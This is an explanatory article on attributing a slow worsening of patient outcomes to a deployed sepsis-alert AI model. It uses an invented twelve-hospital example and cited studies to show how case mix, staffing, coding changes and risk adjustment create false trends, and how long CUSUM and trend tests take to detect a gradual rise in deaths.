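# Telling whether a deployed AI model is causing a slow worsening of outcomes

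## What it means to attribute a decline to a model

Attributing a decline to an AI model means showing that outcomes are worse than they would have been without the model, or with another version of it. The problem is most pressing in medicine. Hospitals use models to read scans, suggest treatment or predict which patients will deteriorate, and a model that worked well at launch can stop working well without any visible fault. According to *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), publications on clinical risk models rose nearly fourfold over three decades, but only a small fraction of them evaluate the models' effects on patients. Most hospitals adopt a model based only on its predictive accuracy.

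### An invented example

In this invented example, twelve hospitals treat a total of 1,000 sepsis patients a month, and 15% of them die. The hospitals switch on a sepsis alert. Over the next year, the death rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, reaching 16.2%. In month twelve, 162 patients die, compared with 150 at the old rate. Over the whole year, there are 78 more deaths than there would have been at the old rate.

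Sepsis is an extreme immune response to an infection that damages the body's own tissues and organs. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) lists fever, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing and confusion among the common signs. Doctors treat it mainly with antimicrobial drugs and intravenous fluids, which work best when started early. The Global Sepsis Alliance's *2026 World Sepsis Day* (2026) cites estimates of 166 million cases and about 21 million deaths worldwide. A death rate of 15% is realistic for hospital patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 18 studies that counted deaths and found a rate of 14%.

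A sepsis alert is meant to get patients treated sooner. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. By Epic's count, 731 American hospitals were using the second version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and nursing assessments. When the score crosses a threshold, the software alerts a member of staff. Two emergency departments in San Diego used a different model, COMPOSER, which alerted the nurse, who decided whether to call a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses answered more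 than half of these alerts by saying they would notify a doctor at once.

The software does not treat patients itself, so its value depends on whether the information it provides improves treatment, which *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) discusses at length. There is some reason to expect that it does, because mortality was about a fifth lower with alerts than without in the studies that Kim and colleagues pooled. But only one of their 22 studies was a randomised trial, and an average over other hospitals cannot establish what happened in these twelve.

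### Four rival explanations

The model may be causing the decline. When Wong and colleagues set the Epic model's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones. They may also give antibiotics to people who do not need them, or attend to a flagged patient while an unflagged one gets worse.

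The patients may have changed. If the hospitals admit older or sicker people than they did a year ago, more patients will die whatever software the hospitals use.

A decline may come from a change in how staff work, even if the model is unaltered. Many hospitals let staff mute alerts for a few hours to reduce interruptions. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting, the Epic model's score fell to 0.53 on a standard accuracy scale, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score fell because early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced the later, correct alerts. Working practices can also change for reasons unrelated to a sepsis model. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, studied four NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England.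 One trust introduced a new electronic record system but no sepsis tool, and its patients' odds of death were 27% higher afterwards, even after adjustment for earlier trends and case mix (such as patients' ages and how ill they were). The uncertainty is wide, from 1% to 61%. If a sepsis alert had gone live in the same month, people would probably have blamed it for the increase.

Or the records may have changed. Suppose the twelve hospitals tighten their definition of sepsis and stop counting 74 mild cases a month, all of whom survive. The same 150 deaths are now divided among 926 patients instead of 1,000, so the death rate rises from 15% to 16.2%. Rates under definitions in actual use can differ by even more. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied several definitions to the same nine hospitals over the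 same months. Mortality was 18.7% under the definition that American public health authorities use for surveillance and 21.9% under one based on the rules for hospital quality reporting.

All four explanations can hold at once, and they can pull in opposite directions.

### The missing comparison

The choice between them depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same patients without the model, or with another version of it. Nobody observes this. The rise of 1.2 points in the example is the sum of the change that would have happened anyway and the effect of the alert. If the death rate would have stayed at 15.0% without the alert, the alert accounts for the whole rise and caused twelve deaths in month twelve. If the rate would have risen to 16.2%, the alert makes no difference. If sicker patients would have raised it to 16.7%, the alert is preventing five deaths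 a month even though the death rate is rising. The hospitals' own figures would be the same in all three cases.

In the San Diego study, in-hospital mortality among sepsis patients fell from 10.3% before the alert to 9.5% after it, a drop of 0.8 points. Boussina and colleagues used the earlier data, adjusted for season and how ill the patients were, to project that mortality without the alert would have been 11.4%, with a plausible range of 9.8% to 13.0%. They therefore credited the alert with a benefit of 1.9 points. More than half of that benefit depends on the projected rise from 10.3% to 11.4%. The projection may well be right, but the team couldn't check it against patients seen without the alert in the same months, because all of its emergency departments were using the model.

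Comparing outcomes with a projection of the earlier trend can also make an apparent benefit disappear. In Honeyford and colleagues' study, the odds of death were lower after three trusts introduced a sepsis screening tool, one on paper and two digital. After adjustment for earlier trends and case mix, only one trust still showed a clear drop at the time of introduction. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, describe a possible case in which outcomes were already improving before launch and the model slows that improvement. A before-and-after comparison would then show better outcomes even though the model is doing harm.

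A counterfactual needs a precise estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, start from three components: the population, the actions compared and the outcome. For the twelve hospitals, one estimand would be the share of adults admitted with sepsis in month twelve who die within 30 days with the alert running, minus the share who would die with it switched off. "With the alert running" includes patients whose nurse ignored the message, so this effect shrinks if nurses tire of the alert, even though acting on it may help as much as it ever did. Hernán and colleagues make the same distinction between the effect of assigning a treatment and the effect it would have if everyone followed the protocol. "Switched off" is also ambiguous,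 because it could mean returning to a paper checklist or having no replacement. Investigators do best to settle these definitions before they see the data. Otherwise, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, they can switch from one effect to another until they find a result, which inflates the rate of false findings.

### A small causal diagram

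The example can be drawn as a diagram with four items: the patient's condition, the alert, the treatment and death. An arrow from one item to another means that forcing the first to change, with everything else held fixed, would change the likelihood of the second. The patient's condition has arrows to the other three, because a sicker patient is more likely to set off the alert, to get treatment and to die. The alert has an arrow to treatment, and treatment has an arrow to death, but no arrow runs directly from the alert to death. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) contains a similar diagram for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge.

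The calendar goes above the row, with an arrow to the alert, which was off before the launch date and on after it. It also has arrows to the patients' condition (winters, an ageing district) and to treatment (staffing, new guidelines). Another arrow goes to the recorded death rate, a new item at the end of the row that depends on coding as well as on deaths. The model's effect runs along a single path, from alert to treatment to death. The calendar's other arrows make the months with the alert differ from the months without it for reasons unrelated to the alert.

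Those other influences are confounders. A confounder is something other than the model that affects outcomes and changes along with exposure to the model, so its effect can be mistaken for the model's. It can be a difference between patients or shifts as well as a change over time. One study of a sepsis warning system reported 18.7% lower mortality, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts staff had confirmed within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates that result at serious risk of bias, because staff plausibly respond faster when patients are more obviously ill and when more people are on duty. Both severity and staffing affect survival independently of the alerts.

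Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between those inputs and the outcome. If a hospital starts admitting older patients, the inputs change. A new treatment protocol can change the relation, so that vital signs that used to precede death now precede recovery. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital whose monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient, which spoils a sepsis model's predictions although nobody's health has changed. The paper mainly argues that one statistical pattern can have several causes, each needing its own remedy. Drift may lead to deaths by making predictions worse, but people often use the word as if it meant harm, when showing harm takes separate evidence that the drift worsened the predictions and that the worse predictions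 led to deaths.

### Three questions that are often run together

People who ask whether a model has "got worse" may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether outcomes are worse than they would be with no model, whether they are worse than they would be with the model as first deployed, or whether the model's predictions are less accurate.

In a variant of the example, the death rate without the alert would have stayed at 15% throughout. The alert at first lowers the rate to 13%, but a year later the rate is 14.5%, so the benefit has shrunk from 2 points to 0.5. In a month with 1,000 patients, 145 now die, compared with 130 if the alert still worked as well as it did at first and 150 if there were no alert. The model has degraded badly, and 15 more patients die each month as a result, but it still saves five. A hospital that switched the alert off because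 the death rate had risen by 1.5 points since launch would make matters worse, and should repair the alert instead.

If the vendor has updated the software since it was first deployed, evaluators could in principle run the original version on today's patients and compare the two. If the code hasn't changed, they have to compare the software's benefit at launch with its benefit now. This requires estimating what outcomes would have been without the software in each period, and an error in either estimate carries over into the result.

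Accuracy is the easiest of the three to monitor, but it is not enough to determine either of the others. A model can stay accurate while staff stop acting on its predictions, so its benefit disappears without any change in the accuracy figures. Measured accuracy can also fall when the model is helping. If a flagged patient gets prompt treatment and recovers, the alert can look like a false alarm. Feng and colleagues show that this makes a model whose predictions staff act on seem to raise more false alarms than it does. A fall in accuracy is therefore a reason to look for harm, but does not establish it. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a focus on model performance alone is insufficient and that monitoring should measure the model's effect on patients. That effect is harder to measure than accuracy, but it is the quantity that matters.

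### Why slow harm is harder to attribute than a sudden fault

Suppose instead that a software update one Tuesday stops the alert from reaching nurses at one of the twelve hospitals. The fault begins on a specific date, patients admitted the week before and the week after are much alike, and little else changes between those weeks. The system's logs may well record the failure, and engineers can reverse the update to see whether the alerts return.

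The start of a slow decline can be hard to date. The hospitals know when the alert went live, but a harm that builds up may begin later. Nurses might respond to every message in the first months and then tire of them. Boussina and colleagues, who followed outcomes for five months, acknowledge that the benefit of a new alert may not last. Changes in the data can also be hard to date. Butler and colleagues observe that some, such as the onset of COVID-19, are easy to locate, while others have unknown or undocumented origins.

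Each death also looks ordinary. An average hospital among the twelve treats 83 sepsis patients a month and loses 12 or 13 of them. By the end of the year it loses 13 or 14. A doctor reviewing the charts will find patients who died of sepsis, some of whom got antibiotics late, as some did before the alert existed. The twelve hospitals together now lose 162 patients a month, and nothing distinguishes the twelve additional deaths from the rest. Chance alone typically moves this monthly total by about 11 deaths in either direction, while the underlying trend adds one death each month.

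Over a year, many things besides the model change, including the season, the junior doctors, clinical guidelines and the coding department's rules. Few of these would matter in the two weeks around a faulty update, but over twelve months any of them could move the death rate by a point. The best comparison also becomes weaker with time. Once every hospital uses the alert, there are no current patients without it, and the last patients whose care did not involve the model were treated in a year with different staff and a different mix of patients. Investigators then have to construct a substitute by projecting the earlier trend, delaying the model at some sites, or finding patients in the same months whose care did not involve it.

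## How patients, working practices and record-keeping produce false trends

### Patients

A change in the patients' ages can produce the whole rise in the twelve-hospital example, even if the alert does nothing. Suppose that 24% of sepsis patients over 75 die and 9% of younger ones, and that neither rate changes during the year. At the start, 40% of the 1,000 monthly patients are over 75. Of those 400 patients, 96 die, as do 54 of the 600 younger ones, for a total of 150 deaths, or 15.0%. By month twelve, 48% of patients are over 75, so 115 older patients and 47 younger ones die, for a total of 162, or 16.2%.

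The usual check is standardisation, in which the analyst applies each age group's death rate in month twelve to the age mix of a year earlier. Here that gives 15.0% again, so ageing accounts for all of the 1.2 points.

Often the mix and the risks both change. A formula that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 splits the difference between two rates into a part for each. For each group of patients, s is its share of the total and r its death rate, with 0 marking the earlier period and 1 the later:

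Change in overall rate = Σ (s₁ − s₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2 + Σ (r₁ − r₀) × (s₀ + s₁)/2

Σ means adding up over the groups. The first sum is the case-mix part, the change due to shifts in the groups' shares, with each death rate held at its average over the two periods. The second sum is the risk part, the change due to shifts in the death rates, with the shares held at their averages. In the example, the case-mix part is 0.08 × 24 − 0.08 × 9 = 1.2 points and the risk part is zero. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives versions for any number of factors. It also distinguishes decomposition from searching for factors that predict an outcome. For example, age predicts death from sepsis well, but it can't explain a rising death rate if the age mix has stayed the same.

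A change in case mix can also hide harm. Suppose the older share falls from 40% to 32% while everyone's risk rises by 1.2 points, to 25.2% for older patients and 10.2% for younger ones. The overall rate stays at 15.0%. The formula gives −1.2 points for case mix and +1.2 for risk. The rise in risk amounts to twelve additional deaths a month, which the overall rate does not show.

The split depends on the groups the analyst chooses. If patients in the over-75 group are getting older or arriving sicker, the resulting deaths are counted in the risk part. The risk part also includes the effects of staffing, treatment and everything else the groups leave out, so it is not an estimate of the alert's effect.

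### Working practices

Staffing can produce the same figures. Suppose 18% of sepsis patients who arrive on short-staffed shifts die, compared with 14% of those who arrive on other shifts, and the share arriving on short-staffed shifts grows from 25% to 55%. The death rate again rises from 15.0% to 16.2%. Standardising for age would leave the whole rise in the risk part, where people could easily mistake it for the alert's effect. A new treatment protocol can instead hide harm from the alert. If better use of antibiotics lowers the death rate by two points while the alert raises it by one, the hospitals will see an improvement.

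Hospitals have often introduced sepsis alerts at the same time as other changes. *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* (Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues, 2022) describes several such changes in England. Financial incentives to screen for sepsis began in emergency departments in 2015 and on wards in 2016, and national bodies recommended a common early-warning score between 2017 and 2019. A hospital that launched an alert in those years was probably also changing several other parts of its sepsis care.

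Some changes in practice move deaths out of the count, such as discharging more dying patients to hospice. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) found in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* that in-hospital mortality among sepsis patients fell by a relative 3.3% a year between 2009 and 2014. Over the same period, discharges to hospice rose by 6.3% a year. When the team counted deaths and hospice discharges together, the fall was only 1.3% a year, which could have been chance. A hospital that launched a sepsis alert in 2009 might have credited it with saving patients who died elsewhere.

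COVID-19 changed hospitals' patients and working practices at the same time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted Epic Sepsis Model alerts in four health systems, aligning the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day (9%). Three weeks after it, the model flagged 1,363 of 6,634 (21%), a 43% rise in alerts even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

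Wong and colleagues attribute the higher alert rate to hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the rate only to about 14% (the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients). The rest of the increase, from 14% to 21%, must have come from additional alerts among the remaining patients. The team didn't measure accuracy, so these could have been correct warnings about very ill people or false alarms set off by an unfamiliar disease. Even correct warnings might not have helped much, because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis.

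The University of Michigan, one of the four systems, paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. The months without alerts therefore include part of the first COVID-19 wave, when patients were unusually ill. Comparing them with months when the alerts were on would make the alerts look protective even if they had never helped anyone.

As the pandemic went on, it produced a second false trend, this time downwards. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (2023), Shappell, Klompas and colleagues followed five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Mortality from COVID-19 sepsis fell from 33.4% in the first quarter to 14.9% in the last, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. If one sepsis patient in six had COVID-19 throughout, overall sepsis mortality would have fallen from nearly 18% to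 under 15%. Adjusting for age would not remove that fall. An analyst would have to separate the two kinds of sepsis, which was hard at first because, as Butler and colleagues note, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020.

### Records

A hospital can lower its recorded death rate without improving anyone's care by counting more mild cases. Suppose it records 1,000 cases a month with a mortality of 15%, then starts counting another 200 mild cases with a mortality of 2%. It now has 154 deaths among 1,200 patients, a rate of 12.8%. If the alert is also doing harm, so that 162 of the original 1,000 patients die instead of 150, the total is 166 deaths and the rate is 13.8%. That is still more than a percentage point below the original 15%, although twelve more people are dying each month.

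Moving the mild cases can also make outcomes look better in the category they leave. If coders used to file these patients under pneumonia, where they were sicker than average, moving them lowers the pneumonia death rate too. Cancer researchers call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. Butler and colleagues give the classic example, in which more sensitive scans move patients from one stage of cancer to another without any change in their health.

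Rhee and colleagues' 2017 study shows how large the effect of coding can be. The team applied one fixed clinical definition of sepsis to the records of 7.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2014, and compared the results with those from the billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. Under the clinical definition, a patient counted as having sepsis if doctors took a blood culture, gave at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or was transferred first) and recorded signs of organ failure, such as a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The team also used a version of the clinical definition that included raised lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors use as a warning sign. The table shows the relative change per year.

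| | Billing codes | Clinical definition | Clinical definition with lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases per admission | +10.3% | +0.6% | +3.5% |
| In-hospital mortality | −7.0% | −3.3% | −5.0% |
| Death or discharge to hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% | −2.0% |

Compounded over five years, the yearly falls in sepsis mortality come to about 30% when cases are identified by billing codes and 15% when they are identified by the clinical definition. The two figures probably differ because doctors and coders got better at recognising sepsis, including mild cases. Among patients who met the clinical definition, the share with an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%.

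The last column shows that clinical data can also mislead. Hospitals were testing lactate more often each year and so finding milder cases, which is why the researchers had decided in advance to leave lactate out of their main analysis. Rhee and colleagues also point out that the clinical definition counts patients on mechanical ventilators, so a move towards masks and nasal oxygen could change who qualifies. The definition is steadier than billing codes, but it still depends partly on how doctors test and treat patients.

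Better coding doesn't always inflate the number of recorded cases. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that sepsis rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 when measured from clinical records, but fell by 2.9% and 4.0% a year when measured by two code-based methods. Investigators therefore can't apply a standard correction for coding and have to find out what happened locally.

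The main change in England came in April 2017, when NHS Digital, then the health service's data body, issued guidance that led coders to record sepsis as the main diagnosis in many cases where they would previously have recorded the underlying infection. Atkin and colleagues counted 8,335 admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis in March and 13,470 in April. These admissions rose from 71,400 in the year before the change to 179,760 in the year after, while their mortality fell from 17.8% to 16.8%. Those figures imply that deaths in this category rose from about 12,700 to 30,200 even as the death rate appeared to improve.

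Atkin and colleagues consider it extremely likely, though not formally proven, that the fall in mortality came from coding less severe cases. No nationwide treatment that could explain the fall began that month. But hospitals applied the guidance differently, and many reported higher sepsis mortality, which they and the Care Quality Commission, the English regulator, investigated. Others reported lower mortality and credited their own programmes. NHS England announced "Hundreds of lives saved through new tech to spot sepsis". When Atkin and colleagues analysed all 126 trusts together, they found none with significantly lower mortality than expected. Some alerts may still have helped, but not enough to be distinguished from the variation between hospitals.

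In the English study of screening tools described earlier, the one trust where Honeyford and colleagues found a clear drop in mortality switched on its alert in April 2017, the month of the new guidance. The team had guarded against the effects of coding changes by studying everyone with a bacterial infection that can lead to sepsis, whether or not a coder had recorded sepsis. A patient whose main diagnosis changes from pneumonia to sepsis should stay in that wider group. This makes the result more credible than a comparison of coded sepsis cases, but coding changes could still affect the wider group. Honeyford and colleagues think that changes in coding and recording are the likely reason for the higher odds of death at the trust that introduced only an electronic record system.

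Changing the set of diagnosis codes can distort the recorded rates of many diseases at once. In October 2015, American hospitals moved from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, two editions of the international list of diagnosis codes, and the number of codes rose from about 14,600 to 71,500. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people from 2010 to 2017. Analysts usually group the codes into broader categories, and the study tested three systems for doing this. In two of them, about one category in six rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. Recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% in one system because it began to include a type of heart attack that it had previously classified elsewhere. Another system had always included that type and showed no meaningful change.

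A sudden jump on a known date is easy to recognise, but roughly one category in ten also changed its trend by 20% or more over the next 26 months, which is more troublesome when looking for slow harm. The category for diabetes with chronic complications nearly doubled at the switch, then climbed by a further 24% of its original level. If a hospital had launched a diabetes model that autumn, the later climb would have looked much like gradual deterioration.

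Sepsis figures show a break at about the same time. *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* (Ramgopal, Horvat and Adler, 2022) used a national survey of visits from 2002 to 2018. Under a definition that combines an infection code with an organ-failure code, cases began to rise in 2016, just after the switch to the new code book. Visits with explicit sepsis codes had been rising since 2011, so the switch can't explain the whole increase. The definitions also mostly picked out different people. Of 551 sampled visits that met at least one of three definitions, only 17 met all three.

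### Why risk adjustment can fail

Analysts usually account for changes in the mix of patients through risk adjustment. They use a statistical model to predict the number of deaths from the patients' recorded ages, diagnoses and other characteristics, then compare this with the number who died. English hospitals have long used a standardised mortality ratio, which is observed deaths divided by expected deaths, times 100. A hospital with 150 observed and 150 expected deaths has a ratio of 100. If coders then record fewer chronic illnesses, the same patients look healthier. If expected deaths drop to 127 as a result, the ratio rises to 118 even though the number of deaths hasn't changed.

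Something close to this seems to have happened at a trust in Shropshire, whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, plotted observed and expected deaths separately for its two hospitals. Observed deaths were fairly stable, but expected deaths had fallen. At the hospital with the larger rise, coders were recording fewer secondary diagnoses per admission. Patients there were also staying longer, which would be surprising if they had become healthier. Mohammed and Stevens couldn't say how much of the rise was due to coding, and worse care of less sick patients would have produced the same pattern. But the trust's own review of case notes had found no significant concerns about care. Looking at the two numbers separately, as Mohammed and Stevens advise, takes little effort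 and would be a sensible first step for a hospital that suspects its AI model.

More thorough coding can hide harm by making outcomes appear to improve. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) compared codes with laboratory and treatment data at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013. The share of patients with clear kidney failure who received the code for it rose from 59.3% to 87.5%. Coders also began applying it to milder cases, and the average rise in creatinine among coded patients fell from 1.99 milligrams per decilitre in 2005 to 1.49 in 2013. Among patients with suspected infection and a code for organ failure, mortality fell from 17.9% to 14.7%. Among those whose organ failure was identified from clinical data instead, mortality barely changed, from 14.1% to 13.8%.

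Among patients coded for severe sepsis at these hospitals, the average number of failing organs rose from 1.78 in 2005 to 2.21 in 2013 according to the codes, but fell from 2.87 to 2.53 according to the clinical measures. An adjustment based on the codes would have treated these patients as getting sicker when they were probably getting less sick. It would have raised the number of expected deaths, which could have hidden deaths caused by a model. The English data have the same problem. The illnesses coded alongside sepsis implied a slightly higher risk of death after April 2017, although Atkin and colleagues believe the newly included patients were less severely ill. They call this a problem of case selection as well as case mix, because the recorded characteristics don't capture how the patients differ.

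The underlying mistake is to assume that a recorded characteristic carries the same risk in every hospital and every year. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* calls this the constant risk fallacy. It also describes a "case-mix adjustment fallacy", which is blaming the quality of care for whatever the adjustment leaves unexplained. It would be the same error to blame an AI model instead.

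AI is now changing the records too. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing*, from the market-research firm Trilliant Health, reports that hospitals billed for more intensive outpatient care after adopting AI note-taking, though it acknowledges that doctors may previously have coded too little. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls claims that AI has raised coding intensity unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including an ageing population. But it also says that the tools can improve coding accuracy, and even that can mislead an investigator. If a hospital adopts an AI note-taker in the same year as a sepsis alert, more accurate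 coding can make its patients look sicker on paper and its adjusted mortality look better.

### When the alert changes the records

The alert under investigation can alter testing and coding too. Honeyford and colleagues explain that digital sepsis tools often add the diagnosis to the record automatically, based on how the clinician responds. In their data, recorded sepsis rose when a screening tool arrived and again when the national coding policy changed. The number of deaths among coded patients rose, but the percentage who died fell. A hospital that looked only at the percentage would conclude that the tool was saving lives, even if it had only added milder cases to the count. An alert that prompts more lactate tests could have the same effect.

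An alert that works can also make the figures look worse. Sepsis by definition involves organ failure, so a patient who gets antibiotics early enough may never count as a case. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 monthly patients are mild cases, and that without the alert ten of them would die, along with 140 of the other 800. The alert gets all 200 treated before their organs fail, and they all survive. The hospitals now record 140 deaths among 800 cases, so recorded mortality rises from 15.0% to 17.5% although ten fewer people have died.

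Risk adjustment can't correct this, and it may remove the effect the investigator is looking for. Suppose that an alert's false alarms distract nurses, treatment starts later, and more patients develop kidney failure as a result. Patients with kidney failure die at a rate of 30% and others at 10%. If the share with kidney failure rises from 25% to 31%, overall mortality rises from 15.0% to 16.2%. An analyst who standardises for kidney failure will find that mortality within each group is unchanged and attribute the entire 1.2-point rise to case mix, even though the alert caused all of it. Kidney failure lies on the causal path from the alert to death, and adjusting for it blocks that path.

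It is safer to adjust only for characteristics that the alert could not have influenced, such as age, or vital signs taken before the software produced its first score. An investigator can also count deaths in a wider group of patients, as Honeyford and colleagues did, and look at a negative-control outcome, one that the alert cannot affect. However, adjusting for fewer characteristics leaves more of the real differences between patients unaccounted for. Some people develop kidney failure because they arrived with a worse infection, and an analyst who ignores kidney failure may blame the alert for their deaths. The hospitals' records don't distinguish those patients from the ones the alert harmed.

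## Detecting a slow decline, and how long it takes

A slow rise in a death rate is easy to miss because chance variation can hide it. In the twelve-hospital example, the death rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, while chance typically moves it by about 1.13 points, the standard deviation of a 15% rate among 1,000 patients (√(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000)).

### Control charts

A control chart tracks a running statistic, and when the statistic crosses an alarm limit, the process has probably changed. Engineers developed these charts for manufacturing, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes how researchers have since applied them to medical AI.

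The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, plots each new figure and raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the usual level. The upper limit for the twelve hospitals is 15.0 + 3 × 1.13 = 18.4%. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once every 370 months. But each alarm depends only on the current month's figure, so the chart barely responds to a slow rise. Even in month twelve, when the underlying rate is 16.2%, the chance of crossing the upper limit is under 3%.

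A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations instead. Each month the analyst calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here z is how far the month's rate lies above its usual level, in standard deviations, and k is a small allowance that stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The sum can't fall below zero, so a run of good months can't produce a negative total that would delay detection of later harm. The alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit, h.

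Suppose the twelve hospitals use k = 0.25 and h = 8, and their first six months go as follows.

| Month | Deaths per 1,000 patients | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 163 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 151 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 148 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 166 | 1.42 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 158 | 0.71 | 1.94 |

In month two, for example, the rate is 1.3 points above 15.0%, or 1.15 standard deviations. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.90. If every later month falls exactly on the rising trend, C passes 8 in month fifteen. The death rate that month is 16.5%, well below the Shewhart limit. By then the trend has added about 120 deaths.

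The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two kinds of chart when the average changes suddenly and stays at its new level. Its CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and both charts can detect falls as well as rises. The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm.

| Size of the jump, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
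| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is much faster for small changes and slightly slower for large ones, which is why many analysts run both.

A gradual rise takes longer to detect than a jump to the same level, because the early months add almost no evidence of a change. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* gives figures for a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8. The average delay is 21.4 observations when the drift is 0.05 standard deviations per observation, and 15.0 when it is 0.1. The hospitals' drift is about 0.09 standard deviations a month, so they could expect an alarm after about 16 months.

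Lowering h would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off on risk models for 16 diseases, introducing an artificial shift partway through each of 48 runs. With the lowest of three alarm limits, the chart detected the shift in 41 runs but raised at least one false alarm in 11. With that limit doubled, only three runs had a false alarm, but the chart detected the shift in 38 runs and took roughly twice as long on average to do so.

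### The arithmetic of delay

Another way to look for a slow decline is to fit a straight line to the monthly rates and test whether it slopes upwards. With n months of data and a monthly standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

An 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level requires a true slope about 2.8 times its standard error. With σ = 1.13 and a slope of 0.1, reaching that ratio takes 23 months. One extra patient dies in the first month, two in the second and so on, so by month 23 there have been about 276 extra deaths.

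The CUSUM's 16 months is an average time to detection, whereas the 23 months gives an 80% chance of detection. The comparison may also unfairly favor the CUSUM, because its calculation treats the 15.0% baseline as known exactly. A baseline estimated from the previous year's 12,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.33 points. If the true baseline is 0.28 points higher than the hospitals' estimate, the average time to a false alarm falls from about 61 years to seven. The slope test avoids this problem by estimating the starting level from the same data, but it needs more months.

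Adding hospitals shortens the time to detection only modestly. The number of months needed is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of patients per month, because a longer series gives both more data and a larger total rise to detect. Four times as many hospitals would cut the wait from 23 months to 15, and eight times as many would cut it to 12. A single hospital with 83 sepsis patients a month would need 53 months, by which time its death rate would have passed 20%. Pooling also assumes that the decline is happening at every hospital. If only one of the twelve is getting worse, including data from the other eleven makes its decline harder to detect.

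A measure that changes sooner or more sharply than deaths can save far more time. Suppose nurses are tiring of the alert, so the share of patients who get antibiotics late rises by one percentage point a month from 30%, and one in ten of these additional late patients dies as a result. Deaths rise by 0.1 points a month, as before, but the slope test would detect the rise in late treatment in six months, after about 21 extra deaths. The hospitals have to choose the right measure in advance, though. If the alert does harm in some other way, such as by drawing attention away from unflagged patients, the share treated late may not rise.

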